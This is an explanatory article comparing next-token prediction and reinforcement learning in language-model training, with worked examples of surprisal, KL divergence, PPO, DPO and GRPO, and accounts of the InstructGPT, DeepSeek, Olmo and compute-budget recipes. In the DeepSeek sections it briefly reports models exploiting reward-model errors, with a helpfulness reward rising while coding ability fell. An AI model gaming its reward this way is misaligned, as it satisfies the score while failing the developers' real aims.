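# Reinforcement learning and self-supervised learning: what each contributes to training language models

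## Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Companies train the models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two ways. In self-supervised learning, the model predicts the next piece of an existing text, and a training program compares the prediction with what the author wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own text. A person, a program or a second model scores that text, and the training program makes high-scoring text more likely.

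Language models are first trained with self-supervised learning on trillions of words, in a stage called pretraining. RL comes later, as part of fine-tuning, and has two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for instance by running a test on code.

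Researchers disagree about how much of a finished model's ability comes from next-token prediction and how much comes from reinforcement learning. Some of the disagreement is about what happens during training, but much of it arises because researchers use the same term for different measurements, so the terms need careful definition.

### What a language model outputs

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing the words "So long and thanks for". The model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. All of the model's writing comes from repeating these steps, so both kinds of training work by changing the probabilities. They do this by adjusting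 the model's parameters, of which a large model has hundreds of billions.

Language models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. In German, tokens are smaller, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 of them in a 12-word title by Einstein.

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Base-2 logarithms give surprisal in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with probability 1 has 0 bits. Training software normally uses natural logarithms, which give nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. *The Craft of Post-Training* (No Starch Press, 2026) gives a typical example in which an average surprisal of 2.3 nats means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.1, and a fall to 1.8 nats means that this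 probability has risen to about 0.165.

### Learning from existing text

In pretraining, the quantity to reduce (the loss) is the total surprisal of the text:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x_t for the token at position t, and T for the number of tokens. The training program uses the gradient of the loss to find which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, then takes a small step that way. This is called self-supervised learning because the text itself supplies the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label it.

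Jurafsky and Martin compare next-token prediction to the Shannon game, named after Claude Shannon, who formalised text prediction in the late 1940s. One player guesses a hidden passage word by word, and the other reveals the correct word after each wrong guess. The guesser therefore learns the right answer every time, however bad the guess was.

### Learning from scores

In RL, the model is given a prompt x and writes a complete response y, which receives a reward R(y), a single number. This process is called an episode. The aim is to raise the average reward J, the sum over all possible responses of each response's probability times its reward.

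The obstacle is that the reward comes from outside the network. A unit test passes or fails, and its verdict has no slope for the training program to follow. The way round it is an identity from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this into J turns the gradient into an average over responses that the model itself produces, and a program can estimate such an average by sampling. The result is the policy gradient:

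$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[ R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) \right]$$

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) compares the reinforcement learning objective with the next-token prediction loss. Both contain the same sum of log probabilities over tokens, but in reinforcement learning the model generates the tokens and the reward multiplies the sum.

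In practice, the multiplier is usually the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward of other attempts at the same prompt. Lambert shows in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that subtracting such a baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update. It also makes below-average responses less likely, including those with zero reward, which would otherwise produce no update. PPO and GRPO, two widely used policy-gradient algorithms, differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of each step.

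### A four-word example

In this example, a model with a vocabulary of four words predicts the next word of the text "She put the flowers away and poured the tea into a". The actual next word is "vase", an unusual choice. The model computes a raw score for each word and converts the scores into the probabilities below. The last two columns give the direction and strength with which one training example pushes each raw score.

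| Word | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Push on seeing "vase" | Push on sampling "cup" and receiving "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.025 |
| mug | 0.30 | 1.74 | −0.30 | +0.015 |
| glass | 0.15 | 2.74 | −0.15 | +0.0075 |
| vase | 0.05 | 4.32 | +0.95 | +0.0025 |

Prediction reveals the word "vase", which carries 4.32 bits. The update raises the score of "vase" strongly and lowers the other three.

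Under RL, the model samples a word. Half the time it samples "cup" and is told only that this is wrong. A perfect reasoner would rule out "cup" and rescale the probabilities of the other words to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This would lower the surprisal of "vase" from 4.32 bits to 3.32, so the feedback provides one bit of information. Two more wrong guesses, "mug" and "glass", would provide the remaining 3.32 bits. Ruling out words this way is tolerable with four words, but real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more.

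With a reward of 0 for a wrong word and no baseline, the policy gradient update is zero, so "cup" stays as likely as before. The last column of the table assumes a baseline of 0.05, the model's average reward here. With that baseline, "cup" goes down slightly and the other words go up in proportion to their existing probabilities, so "mug", which is also wrong, rises the most. "Vase", the correct word, receives a push of 0.0025, compared with 0.95 under prediction.

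The model will guess "vase" one time in twenty, and that guess produces a large update. Averaged over all possible guesses, the RL update points in exactly the same direction as the prediction update but is 0.05 times its size, because the model has a 0.05 probability of guessing right. As that probability approaches 1, the two updates become equal in size. The basic reason for doing RL after pretraining is that a model has almost nothing to learn from if it almost never produces a rewarded response.

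The example favors prediction because it assumes that someone has already written down the right word. If no one has written a working program for a task, there is no text to predict, but a test can still score attempts. Some bits of information are also more relevant than others. Morris and colleagues point out that an example answer doesn't mark which of its features matter, so a model that imitates it has to learn incidental wording along with the method. A reward carries little information, but over repeated samples the signal for features associated with success adds up, while the signal for other features cancels out.

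### Who wrote the text, and how dense the feedback is

One difference between the two methods is that pretraining uses text from existing authors, while RL uses text the model generates. Training is on-policy when the current model has just generated the text, and off-policy otherwise. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* also records a looser usage, common in work on preference data, in which "on-policy" includes text from a slightly earlier version of the same model.

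The two methods also differ in how often they give feedback. Prediction gives feedback on every token. RL usually gives one score for the whole episode, and the simpler algorithms apply that score equally to each token. If an answer has nine sound steps and a mistaken tenth, a low score makes all ten less likely. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools, argues on these grounds that supervised learning provides information in proportion to the number of tokens, while policy gradient methods provide a fixed amount per episode, whatever its length.

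The same company's *On-Policy Distillation* compares RL to playing chess without a coach, where the player learns only whether they won. It compares imitating a stronger model's text to watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions a novice rarely reaches. A model trained only by imitation can make an early mistake that puts it in a situation its examples never covered, and its errors can then compound.

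| Method | Who produced the text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Existing authors | Every token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or other models, with examples chosen for the purpose | Every token |
| Reinforcement learning | The model itself | Usually one score per episode |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | Every token, graded by a stronger "teacher" model |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) belongs with prediction in this scheme because it continues next-token training on example answers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* that it is called "supervised" because each prompt in the data comes with an answer that somebody has selected as correct. People write some of these answers from scratch, and others come from older datasets or from language models. SFT's arithmetic resembles that of pretraining, but as in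 RLHF, people decide what the model should learn.

One can also describe SFT in RL terms. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats it as a policy gradient in which the text comes from a fixed dataset and every advantage equals 1. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) objects to the constant advantage because it gives examples the model has already mastered the same weight as examples it cannot solve. The objection is fair but somewhat overstated, since the gradient shrinks as the model masters a token. If the model had given "vase" a probability of 0.99, its push would have been 0.01.

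Who writes the training text and how much feedback it gets can vary separately. In on-policy distillation, for example, the model writes the text itself, but a teacher model gives feedback on every token. Sparse feedback comes more from the rewards usually used in RL than from RL itself. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) argues this and identifies the single outcome score as the bottleneck. Its example is GRPO, which compares several attempts at one prompt. When all of them fail, every advantage (an attempt's score relative to the group average) is zero and learning stalls.

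A harder case is one where the developer has a model answer questions, keeps the correct answers, and runs SFT on them, with a loss on every token. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), this should easily beat RL by the usual count of bits per token, but it does worse in practice. The count is probably wrong because it assumes that a loss on every token provides new information at every token. Since the model wrote the answer itself, the only new information about the task is that the answer was correct. Morris and colleagues make a similar argument about RL, attributing all of the useful information to the reward. Keeping only the correct answers also discards anything the model could have learned from the incorrect ones.

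### KL divergence

Both camps need a measure of how far training has moved a model. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions P and Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and after RL it answers "yes" with probability 0.9. Here P is the new model and Q is the old one. "Yes" has become 1.8 times as likely, which contributes 0.9 × log₂ 1.8, or 0.76 bits. "No" has become a fifth as likely, which contributes 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or −0.23 bits. The divergence is the sum, 0.53 bits (0.37 nats). It would be zero if the models were identical.

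With the old model as P and the new one as Q, the same change comes to 0.74 bits, so the order matters. Reducing the next-token loss amounts to reducing the divergence with the text's distribution as P and the model's as Q. This order heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something people do write, and it forces the model to cover new material. RLHF usually includes a penalty on the divergence with the model in training as P and a frozen copy of the starting model as Q, which discourages text that the starting model would almost never produce. Lambert notes that many RLVR recipes now leave the penalty out.

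Divergences also add up over the tokens in a response. An average of 0.01 bits per token becomes 10 bits over a thousand tokens, so a published figure means little unless the reader knows whether it is per token or per response.

### Four meanings of "efficient"

Claims that one method is more efficient than the other can refer to at least four quantities:

- Information efficiency is the number of bits available to the model per token processed or per unit of compute.
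- Sample efficiency is the number of examples or episodes that a model needs to reach a given score.
- Compute efficiency is the amount of computation needed to reach that score, including the cost of generating text.
- Label efficiency is the amount of human work needed: answers written, preferences recorded, solutions checked.

Many people who seem to disagree on this subject are comparing different items on that list. For example, one person may be right to call RL inefficient because a long episode yields a single score, and another may be right to call it efficient because a few thousand problems improved a model's math results.

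How much more efficient one training method is than another can depend on what is measured. Thinking Machines Lab compared two ways to raise a small model's score from 60% to 70% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model had already had SFT on 400,000 prompts with answers from a stronger model. By extrapolation, more SFT would have reached 70% at about 2 million prompts. On-policy distillation reached 70% with about 77,000 further prompts, roughly a twentieth of the additional prompts SFT would have needed. It reduced arithmetic operations ninefold if the stronger model's answers already existed, and about thirtyfold if they had to be generated. It reduced hours of processor time about eighteenfold.

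Ranking the methods by the human labelling they need gives yet another order. Pretraining needs none. SFT on human-written answers needs people who can do the task, whereas a preference judgement, as Jurafsky and Martin observe, requires only an opinion about the end result. RLVR needs problems with checkable answers, each of which can be used for many attempts. When checked examples are scarce, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* using them for RL with a model strong enough to discover better behaviour. Token-by-token teaching then passes that behaviour on to the smaller model that people will use.

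## How fine-tuning is done in practice

Most published fine-tuning recipes start with next-token prediction on example answers and then use reinforcement learning (RL), an order that OpenAI set out in 2022. Developers have since changed almost everything else, including the algorithms, the source of the reward and how the base model is prepared. The two kinds of training have also become harder to separate, because developers often train one model to predict text that another model wrote during RL.

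### InstructGPT

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, could continue a passage fluently but often didn't do what a user asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT in three training steps, with the help of about 40 contractors.

In the first step, the contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI ran SFT on 12,725 prompts with those answers. The contractors also wrote 11,295 of the prompts, because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. The loss on held-out examples began to worsen after one pass through the data, but OpenAI trained for 16 passes because human raters preferred the later versions. This showed that predicting a contractor's exact wording was a different goal from writing answers people like. OpenAI started RL from a version trained for only two passes, with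 10% pretraining text mixed in.

The second step produced a reward model. For each of 33,207 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the comparisons outnumber the prompts roughly tenfold. The reward model is itself a language model, with 6 billion parameters. OpenAI replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. When contractors preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, the loss on that pair is

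$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ converts the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that people prefer y_w. If both answers score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 nats. If y_w scores 1 higher than the other answer, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31, while if it scores 1 lower, the loss is 1.31.

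The resulting scores are a noisy measure of what people want. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. In a test on separate groups of contractors, reward models predicted the preferences of contractors whose comparisons they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other contractors 70% of the time. A reward model therefore predicts a contractor's preferences nearly as well as another contractor would.

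The third step is reinforcement learning on 31,144 customer prompts with no answers attached. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it and the episode ends. OpenAI ran 256,000 episodes, about eight per prompt, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

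The term with β is the KL penalty, which uses the frozen SFT model as its reference. OpenAI set β to 0.02, which makes the penalty light. An answer that has become 22,000 times as likely (10 nats) loses only 0.2 points of reward. On the reward model's scale, a 0.2-point gap between two answers means that people would choose the higher-scoring one just 55% of the time.

The term with γ is the pretraining objective again. OpenAI added it because RL alone lowered the model's scores on standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every RL episode, about 2 million examples in all, so the reinforcement learning stage of InstructGPT also included a good deal of next-token prediction.

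### PPO

OpenAI maximized this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Generating text is slow, so PPO generates a batch of answers once and makes several updates from it. OpenAI's batches held 512 answers, which a program split into eight portions for eight updates. After the first of these, the answers no longer come from the current model. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model generated it. For each token it maximizes

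$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}$$

Here A is the advantage, and the clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearer endpoint. OpenAI set ε to 0.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model sampled it. If its advantage is positive, updates can raise the probability to 0.12, after which the expression stops growing and the gradient for that token vanishes. If its advantage is negative, the gradient vanishes once the probability falls to 0.08. The objective takes the smaller of the two terms so that clipping doesn't prevent corrections. For example, if the probability of a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.05 as a side effect of other updates, the gradient still raises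 it.

PPO computes advantages using a value model, a network that predicts at each token the reward the finished answer will receive. Roughly speaking, a token's advantage is positive if the outcome was better than the value model predicted at that point. Training the largest InstructGPT therefore required four networks: the 175-billion-parameter model itself, a frozen copy of the SFT model for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value model.

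### DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model, no value model and no text generation during training. It trains the language model directly on preference pairs, with the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where p_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. This is the reward model's pairwise loss with one substitution. In place of the score r(x, y), DPO puts β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become. The substitution works because, under a KL penalty, the best possible model determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt.

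At the start, neither answer has changed in probability and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer then becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss with β at 0.1 falls only to 0.63, and training still pushes the two probabilities apart with most of its initial strength. With β at 5, the loss falls to 0.001 and training on that pair is practically over. A small β therefore allows the model to move much further from its starting point.

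The gradient of the DPO loss makes the preferred answer more likely, as SFT would, and applies the same update in reverse to the rejected answer. Both updates shrink as the gap between the answers grows. Since only the gap counts, the loss can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. DPO lies between SFT and RL. It uses a fixed set of answers, as SFT does, but it learns from one comparison per pair. Because the set is fixed, DPO can't discover a better answer than those in the dataset and then reinforce it.

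### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipped ratio but drops the value model, and takes the mean reward of a group of attempts as the baseline. Attempt i, with reward r_i, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

and every token in the attempt shares it.

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets two correct answers, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each incorrect one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so GRPO moves probability away from the six failures and toward the two successes.

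| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of an incorrect attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When all eight attempts in a group succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no gradient. This happens about 10% of the time for a problem that the model solves in a quarter of its attempts, and about 92% of the time for one that it solves once in a hundred attempts. GRPO therefore needs problems close to the model's current level, and a developer can use a lot of computation on attempts that don't improve the model.

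*WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting which examples a developer used in training, recorded which prompts produced non-zero advantages. Its RL test set draws only on those prompts. This makes sense because a prompt whose attempts all received the same score should leave almost no trace in the model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) why it prefers GRPO to PPO. PPO uses a value model, which is usually about as large as the model being trained. The value model must predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is hard because a model that reasons at length may later revise or contradict what it has written. In DeepSeek's comparison on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close to it after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage is therefore mostly that it needs fewer computing resources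 and is more convenient.

### DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. For R1-Zero, it skipped SFT and trained the base model directly with GRPO. It used a short template to instruct the model to write out its reasoning and then an answer. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and the right format. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because, in its experience, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's errors during long RL runs.

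R1-Zero's training run lasted 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, which makes about 5.3 million attempts, some twenty times as many episodes as InstructGPT had. The attempts were also much longer than InstructGPT's, with a limit of 32,768 tokens that DeepSeek doubled after step 8,200. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek says the run made 1.6 passes through the data, which would imply about 208,000 distinct questions. Its data table lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions, so either the 1.6 figure is wrong or the table is incomplete.

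The KL penalty did little to keep R1-Zero close to V3-Base, its starting point, because DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited only how far the model moved between replacements.

R1-Zero is the usual example of "pure" RL, a label that is accurate for its fine-tuning but less accurate for its whole training history. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to pretrain its base model, V3-Base, included many answers by OpenAI's models, along with a great deal of mathematics and code. It says that this exposure enables the base model to generate plausible solutions, from which RL can pick out the good ones. Some of what RL reinforced was therefore already in V3-Base's pretraining text, and some of that text came from models that had themselves been fine-tuned.

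R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make a usable product, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages.

| Stage | Method | Data and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | SFT on V3-Base | Thousands of reasoning examples, mostly from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators made readable |
| First RL stage | GRPO | Rule-based rewards, plus a bonus for staying in one language |
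| Second SFT stage | SFT on V3-Base | 804,745 examples |
| Second RL stage | GRPO for 1,700 steps | Rule-based rewards throughout; reward models for the last 400 steps |

The RL questions included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, and 66,000 general prompts for which reward models scored the responses.

The second SFT stage is the most relevant to what RL contributes. DeepSeek had the model from the first RL stage answer a large set of questions several times each, and kept only the correct answers. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other subjects. The examples average 5,355 tokens, so one pass through them covers about 4.3 billion tokens.

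*DeepSeek-R1*'s appendix states that DeepSeek then ran SFT on V3-Base, the original base model. (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, instead has this stage continue from the RL model, but DeepSeek's own account is the better authority.) On that account, DeepSeek discarded the weights from the first RL stage and kept only the text, so R1 acquired the results of that stage by predicting tokens. Both methods therefore contributed to R1's reasoning. Most of the training tokens came from SFT, but the answers came from the first RL stage, and 800,000 worked examples could transfer the ability.

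The reward models for R1 also relied much less on human preferences than InstructGPT's did. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomized. DeepSeek trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It used both reward models only in the last 400 training steps because longer training against a preference reward led the language model to exploit the reward. In one experiment, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the language model's performance on programming problems fell.

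### Two newer recipes

Olmo 3 is a family of models from Ai2, a US research institute. Ai2 released the models in November 2025 together with the means to trace them back to their training data (Ai2, *Olmo 3*). The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes three stages of next-token prediction (pretraining, mid-training and an extension to longer texts), followed by SFT, preference tuning and RL. Ai2 also trained a version by applying RL directly to the base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the previous generation, which Ai2 had already trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR, following its earlier Tülu 3 recipe.

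Because the data is public, outsiders can repeat the stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused the data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the general chat version, which it reports as 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs for DPO. The SFT set includes about 302,000 real conversations with chatbots, 228,000 examples of tool use, 186,000 Python programming tasks and 137,000 prompts with precise formatting instructions. *WildTrace* ran all three fine-tuning stages on the 7-billion-parameter model: two passes of SFT, one pass of DPO and 450 steps of GRPO with eight attempts per prompt. Its learning rate, which scales each update, was 80 times lower for DPO and GRPO than for SFT.

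*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different arrangement. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models but not their training data. For V4, it first trained more than ten specialist models, in fields such as mathematics and coding. Each one went through SFT and then GRPO with rewards for its own field. In the previous version, a final round of RL on mixed tasks followed. V4 has on-policy distillation in its place, with the specialists as teachers. Training minimizes

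$$\sum_{i} w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{E_i}\big)$$

where p_Ei is the output distribution of specialist i and w_i is the weight DeepSeek gives it. A cheaper method looks only at the token that the model actually sampled, and uses the log ratio of the specialist's probability to the model's own as the advantage in a policy gradient. DeepSeek found that this made the gradient noisy and often destabilized training. It compares the probabilities of all 128,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary at every position instead.

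| Model | Stage | Kind of signal | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct | SFT | Prediction | 2.1 million examples |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | DPO | Preference pairs | 150,000 pairs |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | GRPO | Reward | 450 steps, 8 attempts per prompt, in *WildTrace*'s run |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Pretraining, including mid-training | Prediction | 33 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SFT of specialists | Prediction | More than ten models |
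| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GRPO on specialists | Reward | The same models |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | On-policy distillation | Specialists' token probabilities | One final model |

For V4, as for R1, DeepSeek does much of the reward-based training on models it doesn't release, then transfers the results to the released model using a training signal on every token. Xu and colleagues recommend a similar division of labor when checked examples are scarce.

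V4 also goes further than R1 in replacing human judgement. For tasks with no checkable answer, the model being trained now grades answers against written criteria, so DeepSeek no longer trains a separate network to score them. RL improves the model's grading along with its answers. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this requires only a minimal set of human annotations. The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" therefore fits the procedure only loosely, although people presumably still influence what the criteria reward.

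When tasks involve many steps and tool calls, a few slow episodes can hold up a whole batch. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another open-weight model, addresses this with asynchronous RL, in which the model learns continuously from long interactions instead of waiting for the whole batch to finish. Some episodes then usually come from a slightly older version of the model, so the training is on-policy only in the looser sense of the term.

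### Mid-training as preparation for RL

Mid-training uses the same loss as pretraining, on text that developers choose more carefully. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (January 2025), it raised scores on standard benchmarks. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, October 2026) describes a recipe from the chip company NVIDIA, designed instead around the fine-tuning that follows. The recipe trains the model on hundreds of billions of tokens, in sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. Most of the text is natural material from software projects, such as whole code repositories, proposed changes, edit histories and build logs. A small share is transcripts of AI agents at work.

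Mid-training could help because GRPO gets a learning signal only from groups of attempts that include both successes and failures. Suppose a base model completes a certain kind of task once in a thousand attempts. Less than 1% of groups of eight attempts will then contain a success, and the rest provide no signal. If mid-training raises the success rate to one in ten, 57% of groups will contain both successes and failures, about seventy times as many as before, with no change to the RL algorithm.

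SFT could raise the success rate too, but Singhal and colleagues note that SFT data is mostly synthetic and that very long SFT stages can make a model harder to improve with RL. One plausible reason is that imitating similar answers for a long time makes a model's attempts more alike, so attempts in a group tend to succeed or fail together. Pretraining typically uses short stretches of text and includes almost no agent transcripts. Mid-training lets a developer add long documents and examples of agent behavior while keeping most of the data varied and natural.

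Measuring what the stage contributes is difficult. Singhal and colleagues found that tests of the base model didn't reliably predict results after fine-tuning, so they judged each data mixture by giving the model a short, fixed round of SFT and then testing it. This complicates any comparison of a model before and after RL, because a low score beforehand may mean that the base model lacks an ability or only that the test failed to bring it out.

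Models produced the agent transcripts, and many of those models had probably been trained with RL. A developer who mid-trains on transcripts from RL-trained models is using prediction to teach behavior that another model first learned through RL.

### What closed laboratories don't disclose

Singhal and colleagues write that developers of frontier models now include a mid-training stage but have published little about how they build it. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, a Reuters story from September 2026, also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic neither offer their models for download nor disclose the data and techniques behind them. By contrast, IFM, the institute in the headline, released the weights, data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its K2 Horizon models.

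Outsiders therefore have no prompt counts for the current models behind ChatGPT and Claude like those OpenAI published for InstructGPT. They don't know how many episodes those models went through, how much of the reward came from people, or whether the released weights were trained with RL directly or learned from other models that were. Estimates for closed models have to extrapolate from developers that publish their methods, such as DeepSeek and Ai2, and those developers differ from one another on all of these points.

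## Compute spent on each stage and what it buys

In 2022, OpenAI's reinforcement learning run for InstructGPT used less than 2% as much computation as the pretraining of GPT-3. By early 2026, at least one developer was using more computation to fine-tune a model than had been used to pretrain its base model. Figures from the years in between are hard to compare because developers count different stages and use different units.

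| Date | Model | What the developer counts | Relative to pretraining | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | InstructGPT (OpenAI) | RL, with some pretraining text mixed in | 1.6% | Arithmetic operations |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | All fine-tuning | 0.2% | GPU-hours |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL | 3.6% | GPU-hours |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | RL and SFT | 5.3% | GPU-hours |
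| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | RL | About 100%, read from a chart | Not stated |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | All fine-tuning | More than 10% | "Cost" |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | All fine-tuning | More than 100% | Not stated |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | All training after the base model | About 570% | Not stated |

### What the figures include

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and its RL took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The RL figure includes the next-token prediction that OpenAI mixed into that stage, so RL itself took less than the 1.6% in the table.

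The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2,664,000 GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for all fine-tuning. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at DeepSeek's price of $2 per hour. Fine-tuning probably took so few hours partly because V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of an R1-series model. The 5,000 hours don't appear to include that model's own training.

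*DeepSeek-R1* lists 101,000 hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the SFT data and 41,000 for R1 itself. The total is 147,000 hours, or $294,000, on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, a press account of the *Nature* version, gives the same cost and number of chips. The 5.3% in the table covers both R1-Zero and R1. R1's own training took only 1.5% as many hours as its base model's, but it relied on examples that R1-Zero generated.

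A year after V3, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) put the fine-tuning budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Fine-tuning now consisted of large RL runs on specialist models in six fields, SFT on the specialists' outputs, and a final RL stage of thousands of steps. DeepSeek argues that open models had fallen behind closed ones on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little on fine-tuning. The Chinese company MiniMax also spent more than DeepSeek had on R1. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the RL stage of MiniMax's M1 model used 512 H800s for three weeks, about 258,000 GPU-hours, and cost $530,000.

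The evidence on Grok 4 is weaker. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a chart from xAI's launch video suggesting that RL used as much compute as pretraining. He has to infer the amounts for OpenAI's models. He estimates that o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. GPT-5 matches o3 on two benchmarks with about a third as many tokens, which he considers consistent with another tenfold increase. As an illustration, he supposes that RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3. Another tenfold increase would bring GPT-5 to 100%, but he doubts that OpenAI had quite reached that level. Estimates of this kind are accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

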